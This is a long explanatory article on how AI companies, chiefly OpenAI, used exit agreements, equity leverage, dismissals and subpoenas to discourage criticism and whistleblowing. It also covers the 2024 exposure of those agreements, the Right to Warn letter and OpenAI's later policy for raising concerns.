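# Legal and Contractual Pressure by AI Developers on Critics and Former Staff

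## Who knows about safety failures, and how companies can discourage them from speaking

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers make public promises about safety, such as promising to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. Since 2024, several developers have faced accusations that they use contracts, dismissals and court procedure to discourage people from reporting broken promises. The best-documented cases concern OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Until May 2024, it asked departing staff to sign exit agreements promising not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. In 2025, its lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised it. Similar disputes have since involved Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's company xAI.

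Most of these measures are ordinary tools of business law and have legitimate uses. They matter for AI safety because so few people can tell when a company has broken a safety promise.

### How the outside world finds out

Suppose a company has promised six weeks of safety testing for each new model but allows only one week under pressure from a rival's launch. Customers can't tell from the product that testing was cut short. The people who know are the testers, the manager who shortened the schedule and perhaps a few colleagues who objected.

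In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their protective measures and the seriousness of various risks. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Without effective government oversight, they argued, the companies' current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

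The signers were arguing for their own freedom to speak, but the factual part of their claim is hard to dispute. The legal part is slightly out of date. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models that also protects whistleblowers. Insiders are still needed under a disclosure law, because someone has to notice when a company's disclosure is wrong or incomplete.

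Staff at other laboratories describe the same dependence. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports that an anonymous DeepMind employee told the Washington Post that speaking out is often the only way people learn of harms and potential harms. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee recounts sending a proposal to Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, and seeing it stall until Google signed a Pentagon deal "without restrictions against killer robots or mass AI spying". The contract was reported in the news, but only an insider could have disclosed the internal warnings and management's assurances that Google would not sign. The essay is also one person's account of a dispute that the person lost, and readers have to allow for that.

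Journalists and small nonprofits are the other group. They collect information from insiders and court files, check it and publish it, but rarely witness safety failures themselves. For example, Nolan (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", in which two nonprofit watchdogs compiled legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts to question OpenAI's governance and safety culture.

Critics and former staff need each other. On 11 May 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, confirmed in a comment on the web forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's nondisparagement agreement. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements that referred to his disclosure. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Piper has not confirmed that the comment prompted her reporting.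 Still, the sequence suggests that a single comment can be enough to prompt an investigation, and that much may stay hidden if the first person keeps quiet. Lawyers use the term "chilling effect" when people withhold lawful speech because they fear the consequences.

### What the two kinds of clause forbid

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal confidential information, while a nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. People often confuse the two, partly because one document can contain both.

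An engineer might leave an AI company knowing that a model failed an internal safety test in 30 of 100 trials. An NDA would stop the engineer from quoting that figure, but not from comparing the company's published safety report with press coverage of accidents and writing that the company is careless. A nondisparagement clause would forbid that article too, even though every fact in it is public. Truth is generally a defence against a defamation claim, but accurate criticism still breaks a promise not to criticise.

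After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo was "still not completely free to speak", in words that AIWI quotes, because he remained bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. But he kept the right to criticise OpenAI by refusing the exit agreement.

An NDA alone can keep a warning from including much detail. *A Right to Warn* describes no specific incident at any company, an omission that Platformer's headline *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* refers to. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. Those agreements may fully explain the omission, but some signers may also have had general worries and no particular failure to report, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

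AI companies do have a clear reason to require confidentiality. Their staff take valuable knowledge to competitors, and companies sue each other over it. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* that within weeks Apple had also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, while OpenAI was seeking $1 million in legal fees from xAI. In October, OpenAI alleged that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

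These disputes between rivals over products are very different from warning the public about safety. Hilton and colleagues accepted this distinction when they asked companies to let staff raise risk-related concerns in public "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

The usual reason for a nondisparagement clause is to end a dispute. When an employee claims unfair treatment and the employer denies it, they may settle for a sum of money, and neither wants the other to continue the argument in the press. The clause can bind the company as well as the employee. This justification is weaker when there was no dispute, or when the company offers departing employees only what they already own.

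### Why equity gives a company leverage

Technology companies often use equity to enforce promises of silence. Equity makes up most of many tech workers' pay, according to Business Insider. They accept a lower salary in exchange for a share in the company that could one day be worth millions.

Workers receive the share in instalments, a process known as vesting, which is meant to give them a reason to stay. If a worker receives a grant of 400 units that vests evenly over four years and leaves after two, 200 units have vested and the other 200 lapse. Workers who leave early normally lose their unvested equity, but they have already earned the vested part, so losing it would be more like handing back wages.

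Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on future profits. Sherwood News contrasts these with the stock options and restricted stock units that other technology companies use. *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide for OpenAI staff from the wealth manager Aspiriant, says that the restructuring turned PPUs into common stock and that newer grants are often restricted stock units.

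PPUs and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because no stock exchange trades them. Holders typically wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for outside investors to buy from staff. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes an early one, in which investors bought employees' profit units. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a share if they had received their units more than two years earlier (Fortune, 2024). The sums had grown by October 2025, when more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion in total, or nearly $11 million each on average, according to *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained* (Negi, citing Reuters).

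A private company has sound reasons to control sales of its shares, such as knowing who its shareholders are. But eligibility rules also give it a second way to pressure former employees. Besides threatening to cancel their equity, it can threaten to exclude them from the sale. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's account of a former employee who faced both threats, the second after he had declined to sign and looked for a lawyer. The company can carry out either threat without first going to court, which leaves the former employee to sue.

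### Dismissal, lawsuits and subpoenas

Current staff also have a job to lose. Most US employers may dismiss people without giving a reason, but the law prohibits certain motives, including retaliation, which means punishing an employee for raising a legally protected concern. Employers need some power to dismiss people who do poor work, leak secrets or hold posts the company no longer wants to fund. But a company can cite any of these reasons when it removes a critic, leaving outsiders with two conflicting accounts. In a June 2026 lawsuit, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank alleges that the company fired him for raising safety concerns, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* adds that he warned about risks in the company's chatbot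 Grok, including discriminatory bias. The complaint presents only his side and does not prove the company's motive.

A company has no contract, equity or salary to use as leverage over an outside journalist or nonprofit, so it has to apply pressure through the courts. It can sue a critic directly. It can also use a third-party subpoena to demand evidence from a critic in a lawsuit against somebody else, because discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence, extends to people outside the case. A recipient who objects must do so formally, on grounds such as excessive breadth or associational privilege, the First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal communications. This is routine work for a company with a large legal department, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to pay a lawyer to go through years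 of messages.

Litigants do need such powers, because a defendant who suspects that a rival is secretly paying for a campaign against it can hardly test the suspicion without asking the campaigners. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its 2025 subpoenas, suggesting that the nonprofits it targeted had some connection to Elon Musk, its opponent in court. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas, according to an NBC News report excerpted in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), a page from the San Francisco Foundation, itself one of the critics. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and a form of intimidation.

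### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit owns 26 percent of the corporation, Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent, and staff and other investors own the remaining 47 percent. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the nonprofit remains in control and that the company had talked for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the nonprofit and the corporation have virtually identical boards.

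Elon Musk, a co-founder who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued in 2024, accusing chief executive Sam Altman and his deputy of turning the organisation into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that an advisory jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the verdict. The jury did not rule on the accusations, and Musk announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

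### Main events, 2024 to November 2026

- February 2024: Musk sues OpenAI in a California state court; he starts again in federal court in August.
- April 2024: Kokotajlo announces his resignation from OpenAI.
- 17 May 2024: Vox publishes Piper's first report on the exit agreements, and Altman apologises soon afterwards.
- 22 May 2024: Vox reports that Altman and other executives signed documents containing the equity threat, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* recounts.
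- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees publish *A Right to Warn*.
- July 2024: OpenAI whistleblowers complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and Anthropic says it is dropping nondisparagement terms from its standard severance agreements, by AIWI's account.
- April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees ask to be heard in Musk's case, and OpenAI countersues Musk, as Fortune (2025) reports.
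- May 2025: Senator Chuck Grassley introduces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress.
- June 2025: Two watchdog groups publish "The OpenAI Files".
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- October 2025: NBC News reports the subpoenas to nonprofits; OpenAI completes its restructuring.
- 18 May 2026: Musk loses his case against OpenAI.
- 9 June 2026: The former xAI engineer sues over his dismissal.
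- 3 November 2026: The Washington Post reports a staff protest against DeepMind's nondisparagement clause; Google replies that it does not apply the clause to former staff and has changed new contracts, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

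## How OpenAI's exit agreements tied vested equity to silence

OpenAI used four documents to tie departing employees' vested equity to their silence. Staff accepted a unit grant agreement when they received their equity, and a founding agreement governed the company behind that equity. When they resigned, OpenAI sent them a termination letter and an exit agreement titled "General Release". Piper (2024) first described the exit terms on 17 May in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, and Vox published key documents within a week.

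### What staff accepted when they joined

OpenAI's staff held their equity indirectly, through PPUs. These were units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, which had a stake in a second company, Aestas, LLC. Under Section 4 of the unit grant agreement, anyone who left with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them.

In business, a release of claims usually means a promise not to sue over the past. An employee who signs one gives up, for example, any claim to a bonus they think the company owes them. The phrase does not suggest a promise about future speech, so a new employee had little reason to question it.

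OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Altman signed on 10 April of that year, set the penalty for missing the deadline. Anyone who left and did not sign a release within 60 days would lose all their units. The cancellation took effect from the day of departure, so they would also have to return any payments received on the units since then.

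This agreement described the release as covering matters up to the day of departure, which fits the ordinary meaning of the word. But it also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could decide what it contained after the employee had earned the equity. The agreement protected some of the departing employee's rights from this power, such as the right to have the company cover certain legal costs, but none of those protections concerned speech. These terms do not settle whether a court would have accepted a "release" that also imposed silence.

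The founding agreement gave OpenAI other powers over former staff. Holders could not transfer units without the company's consent, and OpenAI still warns on its website that any transfer without its written consent is void. That left tender offers as the practical way to sell. The manager of Aestas, another OpenAI company, set the timing and price of each tender offer and decided how many units people could sell and who could take part. Former employees excluded from an offer would still be entitled to a share of any profits paid out, but the company might never make a profit, according to a notice on the agreement's first page.

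OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units at any time, at its own discretion, for their fair market value. This is milder than cancellation because the former employee gets paid, but if the company is growing fast, a forced sale can make them miss out on large later gains.

Another clause was narrower than the press coverage suggests. Vox reported that OpenAI could reduce the vested equity of any employee it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion". Under the agreement itself, OpenAI had that discretion only if it had removed the holder on certain grounds, and the end of employment was not enough by itself. The grounds included "Cause", a contract term that usually means serious misconduct, and a good-faith judgement by OpenAI that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". An executive who thought public criticism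 was damaging the business could have tried to use the second ground against a critic, though Vox reported no case of this.

### What leavers had to sign

In its termination letter, OpenAI (2024) reminded the employee that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. The letter was mostly routine, and the reminder appeared alongside notices about the employee's last day, returning the laptop and when health insurance would end.

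The General Release came separately. A contract normally needs "consideration", something of value that each side gives the other. The only benefit Paragraph 1 listed for the employee was keeping the units that had already vested. Paragraph 2 confirmed that the employee would receive no other money or equity under the agreement. There was no severance pay, and unvested units lapsed as usual.

In return, the employee first gave up legal claims, including claims they did not yet know they had. The release covered claims under thirteen named statutes, as well as claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing. Someone who believed OpenAI had punished them for raising a safety concern would therefore lose the right to sue over it, as far as the law allows. They could still complain to a government agency, but they waived any money that might result.

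The nondisparagement clause was in paragraph 14. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, investors and affiliates. It had no end date and no exception for true statements, and OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee.

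The wording about harm to reputation left former employees a little room to speak. A former engineer who mentioned a technical flaw at a conference could argue that the remark was not meant to harm OpenAI's reputation. That argument would be much harder to make for someone who wanted to warn the public that OpenAI was neglecting safety, because such a warning can hardly be effective without hurting the company's reputation.

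Paragraph 10 also required the employee to keep the agreement's terms "completely confidential", "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, but they were liable if any of those people repeated the terms. Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it. Read literally, paragraph 10 covered the terms and the settlement amount, so a former employee could perhaps have admitted to signing something, but telling a reporter "I'm not allowed to criticise OpenAI" would have disclosed a term.

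This secrecy made the nondisparagement clause more effective. Because former staff could not say that a contract bound them, the public could not tell whether a silent person had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them. Employees who were thinking of leaving also could not learn from former colleagues what the exit papers contained. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future AI systems, left in May 2024. His first public message was "I resigned", and people spent several days guessing at the reason before he explained that he was worried about the company's safety culture. Piper connected the general silence of former staff to the exit agreement, but did not report whether Leike had signed one.

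The General Release also contained an NDA. Its definition of proprietary information included policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies", as well as trade secrets and computer code. That definition could cover much of what an outsider would need to check a safety promise, such as how many people worked on testing.

The exceptions allowed an employee to give information to state and federal agencies, obey a court order and exercise rights that no contract can waive, including the right of workers to act together over their working conditions. An employee ordered to speak had to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly in writing. The exceptions did not cover warning journalists or the public about a danger that broke no law.

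Former employees who signed could still lose their equity. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity, claim damages and legal fees, and seek an order to stop the person speaking. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury, and the loser would generally pay the winner's legal fees. Under the agreement's terms, criticising the company even 20 years after signing would still put the equity at risk.

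### Seven days to decide

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the General Release in the exit papers became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days, even though the termination letter allowed 60 days to deliver a release. An employee who missed the first deadline could still deliver a release within the 60 days, but it had to be acceptable to OpenAI, so the employee depended on the company to reissue the old one or approve a new one.

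A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and have them review a waiver this long. Paragraph 9 still required employees to confirm that they were signing without duress, understood the consequences, and had either used a lawyer or chosen not to.

When one departing employee asked for another week to sign, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". OpenAI told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

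Vox asked four experts in employment and labour law whether this was standard in the industry. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Kokotajlo later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nondisparagement agreements are fairly common when people leave technology companies, but that employers more often offer a bonus or other payment in exchange.

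Most former employees gave in and signed, according to Vox. When one man held out and sought a lawyer, OpenAI switched to a new threat, writing in new documents that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale of equity the company arranged.

This second threat was probably easier for OpenAI to carry out. Cancelling units is a visible act that a former employee can challenge as the seizure of earned pay. Excluding someone from a sale only requires leaving their name off a list. The former employee would still own the units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing away.

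### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and part of his job was to forecast AI progress. He told the New York Times, in a report the NZ Herald carried, that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers.

In that report, he estimated that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME put the amount at about $2 million.

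Kokotajlo's interview with Patel is the fullest account of how a departing employee weighed whether to sign. He and his wife discussed it for some time, consulted friends and took legal advice. He knew several people who had signed on their last day without reading everything. He said the papers put the warning about equity at the top and the promise not to criticise the company a couple of pages later. The published General Release has the same order, with the equity in paragraph 1 and the nondisparagement clause in paragraph 14.

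Another argument, which was harder to dismiss, was that Kokotajlo could sign, keep the money and criticise OpenAI anyway, because the company would surely not dare to sue a former employee over a blog post. He suspected that many others had accepted this reasoning. The prediction may have been a good one, but anyone who acted on it had to make a promise they planned to break and trust that OpenAI would never use paragraph 11.

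The threat did not look like a bluff to Kokotajlo at the time, though Patel suggested that it looked like an obvious one in hindsight. Kokotajlo did not know whether the terms were standard, expected at most a small news story, and was afraid of accidentally breaking the law. "I was so afraid during that whole process," he said, adding that he had been more afraid than he needed to be.

He also had unusual reasons for being willing to lose the money. After two years at OpenAI, his family was comfortable without it, and he thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, which made extra savings seem less important than the freedom to speak. A colleague with a mortgage and more ordinary expectations could share all his safety concerns and still sign.

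Kokotajlo kept his equity, as he confirmed in May 2024, according to his encyclopedia entry, *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. Early coverage had suggested otherwise. Piper's first report said he had to surrender a huge sum, and Futurism noted that OpenAI's denial seemed to contradict his account.

The 60-day period explains most of the contradiction. Kokotajlo quit in April, so his deadline could not have passed before 31 May, two weeks after Piper's report. When OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, Kokotajlo had given up his units by refusing the condition for keeping them, but the date for cancelling them had not arrived. By then, OpenAI had publicly promised to let everyone keep their units, so his case does not show what the company would have done without the publicity.

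Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher who left that spring, also refused to sign, but as Kokotajlo understood it, he had no vested equity to lose because he had been at OpenAI for less than a year. Under the founding agreement's standard schedule, nothing vested in the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over three years. OpenAI reportedly offered to let some of his equity vest if he signed, which still amounted to paying for his silence.

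### Whether it matters that OpenAI never cancelled any units

After Piper's first report, an OpenAI spokesperson told her publication, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity." The company added that it would not do so if people refused to sign. Altman repeated both points the next day when he apologised. Sources close to the company told Piper that the second point was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When Piper asked whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

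OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's vested units may well be true. Neither Vox report established that it had, and Kokotajlo, who readers thought had lost his units, turned out to have kept them, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI confiscated its former employees' pay.

But leavers had to decide before they knew what OpenAI would do. A threat can have a large expected cost even if the company is unlikely to act on it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a leaver has $2 million of vested units and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that OpenAI will cancel them if they refuse to sign. The expected cost of refusing is 0.10 × $2,000,000, or $200,000.

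That figure leaves out the risk of being excluded from tender offers. Suppose OpenAI leaves the units alone in the other 90 percent of cases, but bars the former employee from selling in one of every five of those cases. Suppose also that being unable to sell for years halves the units' value to the former employee. This adds 0.90 × 0.20 × $1,000,000, or $180,000, bringing the expected cost of refusing to $380,000.

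An expected cost of $200,000 understates the pressure on someone whose wealth is nearly all in the units. If the departing employee has $300,000 in other savings, cancellation would reduce their wealth from $2.3 million to $300,000. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to a person. On that assumption, the employee would pay roughly $424,000 to remove just the 10 percent risk of cancellation, more than twice the expected loss.

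Refusing to sign mostly benefits other people. If the leaver has a warning to give, the public gains from hearing it, while the leaver gains a clear conscience but may also attract unwelcome attention. Someone with $2 million in equity who values the freedom to criticise OpenAI at $50,000 would sign if they thought the chance of cancellation was above 2.5 percent, because the expected loss from refusing would then exceed $50,000. A letter stating that the units depended on a signature would be enough to convince many people that the risk was that high, even if OpenAI had no reputation for cancelling equity.

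A record of no cancellations is also weak evidence of what the company was prepared to do, because the more people a threat persuades, the fewer occasions there are to carry it out. If 98 of 100 departing employees sign, only two refuse. Even if the company would cancel the units of one refuser in ten, there is an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) that both keep theirs. OpenAI's statement would have been stronger evidence if it had included the number of people who had refused and kept their units before the story broke.

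The company's emails are harder to reconcile with its defence that it never intended to cancel anyone's equity. When a departing employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI's representative warned them about their equity instead of granting the time and assuring them that their units were safe. The representative may have misunderstood the policy, but the warning was consistent with the termination letter and the founding agreement.

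Fear may not explain every signature. By Kokotajlo's account, some people signed without noticing the clause. Others probably had no wish to criticise OpenAI, or expected to ignore the promise if they ever did. The published documents do not show how many leavers belonged to each group. For those who read the papers and had something critical to say, the threat's effect depended on what they believed when they signed, and OpenAI's later assurance came too late to change that.

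The defence also did not cover exclusion from tender offers. When Vox asked about that, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. This would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but it did not address people who had refused to sign, such as the man who had received the threat. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

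Being able to sell vested equity matters a great deal to former employees who hold it, even when nobody is threatening them. Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, who had just started a company and still could not sell his vested equity. He said he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it" because it made up a huge proportion of his net worth, though he did not accuse OpenAI of punishing him.

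## How the agreements were exposed and withdrawn in 2024

Kelsey Piper first reported OpenAI's nondisparagement clause and the threat to vested equity on 17 May 2024. By the company's own account, the threat had been in place since 2019. OpenAI gave up the clause six days after the report.

That week began with the launch of a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Then Leike resigned, as did Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who had led the safety team with him. Sutskever had taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so outsiders had reason to suspect a quarrel. He left with a friendly message about OpenAI's future, which made Leike's terse one stand out. Piper's report attributed the silence of former staff to the exit agreement, whose text she had seen.

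### What Altman said he knew

On Saturday 18 May, the day after Piper's report, Altman wrote on X that there had been "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs". He called this embarrassing and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He said his team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee who was worried about an old agreement could contact him. This was a small concession, because former employees who used it had to tell the chief executive that they wanted to be free to criticise his company.

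Four days later Vox published documents from a leak of several hundred pages. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who had run the personnel department, had signed the termination letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release. Altman had provided all three signatures on the last page of the founding agreement of the company that held the staff's equity.

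This evidence is worse for Kwon than for Altman. The termination letter is short and states the threat to vested units in one plain sentence that a signer could hardly miss. The founding agreement is a long corporate document, which chief executives often sign on a lawyer's advice. It required a release but did not mention criticism of the company, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the promise not to criticize it.

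Altman had denied knowing about the equity provision, but the founding agreement he signed contained it. Either he signed without taking in a clause that put his employees' largest form of pay at risk, or he knew about it and his denial was false. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without his knowledge and received no direct answer. Even a careful executive might have knowingly approved terms so likely to cause a scandal if he expected them to stay secret. They had stayed secret for five years, largely because departing employees also had to promise not to reveal them.

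OpenAI may also have kept using the old terms after it noticed the problem. In a message to staff that Vox obtained, Kwon wrote that "The team did catch this ~month ago", which would mean some time in April. Yet OpenAI was still issuing exit papers with the old terms, signed by Lightcap, on 29 April. New paperwork can take lawyers weeks, but if OpenAI never meant to make the threat, it could have stopped issuing the old papers the day it noticed.

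Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that Altman had lied. He gave a declaration in support of Musk's case, in which the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to hear twelve former employees, as Fortune reported in April 2025. Markov recalled that Altman denied any knowledge of the clause at a company-wide meeting shortly before Vox published the documents. Futurism quotes him as saying the episode showed him that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to ...". His declaration is good evidence of what Altman told staff, but he seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same signatures as everyone else.

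Altman testified under oath at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, but the trial does not appear to have settled who approved the clauses. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman's honesty in general. He asked whether Altman had misled people in business, and Altman answered, "I do not think so." According to DW, Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. Witnesses also discussed emails, text messages and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the court record may contain more about who approved the clauses than the news coverage did.

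### What the memo promised and left open

On the evening of the second Vox report, OpenAI went further than Altman had, telling Vox that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It wrote to former staff the next day, 23 May.

In the memo, OpenAI acknowledged that it might have told former employees they had to sign a release containing a nondisparagement provision to keep their vested units. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the memo as saying that, whether or not they had signed, OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". This protected people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo. CNBC, which also saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement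 or nonsolicitation terms. The latter typically forbid former employees to recruit old colleagues.

The exception for mutual clauses left some former employees bound. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees but gave no number for the rest. OpenAI had an argument for the exception. Under a mutual clause the company has also promised to keep quiet, so releasing only the employee would have left only the company bound. But an employee needs some bargaining power to get such a promise from an employer. The people still bound were therefore probably more senior than most, and senior people tend to know more about how a company makes its safety decisions.

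The memo left the duty of confidentiality in place, so former staff could now criticise OpenAI but could not quote its internal test results.

OpenAI also did not promise equal access to tender offers. Piper asked the company to commit to never excluding people from a sale for criticising it or refusing to sign something, but it had not made that commitment by the time of her second report. The founding agreement still let OpenAI decide who could sell. Former employees took part in the sale to SoftBank that December, so the company was not excluding them as a group. A critic had more reason to worry, because OpenAI could exclude one person without changing the rules for anyone else.

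It was also unclear how firmly the memo bound OpenAI. A new agreement signed by both sides can cancel an old promise, but a company's statement that it will not enforce a clause leaves the clause in the contract, and the other side has to trust the company. Former staff had also given nothing in return for the memo, so it lacked the consideration that a contract normally needs. Even so, courts can hold a company to a promise that people have reasonably relied on. A former employee who published criticism because of the memo would have a strong defense if OpenAI sued, and the lawsuit would be a public relations disaster for the company. The memo was probably enough protection for someone who wanted to post an opinion online, but someone with millions of dollars in unsold units might reasonably have wanted a signed agreement.

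*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few of the people concerned publicly confirmed their release at first. Some may have had nothing to say.

### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter with thirteen signers, appeared on 4 June, less than two weeks after the memo. It called for every advanced AI company to accept four principles, which went well beyond what OpenAI had just conceded.

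1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
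4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The word "hindering" in the first principle would cover exclusion from a tender offer, which OpenAI's promise not to cancel units did not cover. The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the company would have to tolerate some leaks and the employee would in practice judge whether the other channels had failed. To limit this, the signers agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. They reasoned that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

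Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The six who stayed anonymous included all four signers who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The anonymous signers gave no individual reasons, but the letter states that some of the group feared retaliation. OpenAI's memo had covered what happens to people after they leave and gave current staff no new job protection. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. In July, whistleblowers also complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements.

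### OpenAI's policy for raising concerns

OpenAI already had an anonymous reporting line when the letter came out. According to OpenAI's current policy page (2026), the company introduced this "Integrity Line" in April 2024, a month before the first Vox report. It published the policy behind the line in October 2024. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that no other leading AI developer had yet published its own.

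The first version was three pages long and offered little to someone with the worries described in the letter. OpenAI (2024) promised to investigate possible breaches of the law or its own rules, including those on AI safety. If an employee objected to a product launch or research plan that broke no rule, OpenAI would refer the objection to the team responsible for that subject. A tester who thought a launch was rushed could therefore expect the complaint to go to the people who had scheduled it.

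The current policy dates from 12 January 2026 and is much broader. OpenAI (2026) now accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in testing or launch procedures and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The compliance team reviews each concern with subject experts. The team may decide that the right people have already considered the matter, or refer it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.

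OpenAI does not regard this review of safety concerns as a formal investigation. It sets no deadline and promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. For reports of misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. These targets also cover intentional breaches of a safety policy, which count as misconduct, but may not cover careless breaches or dangers that no policy addresses.

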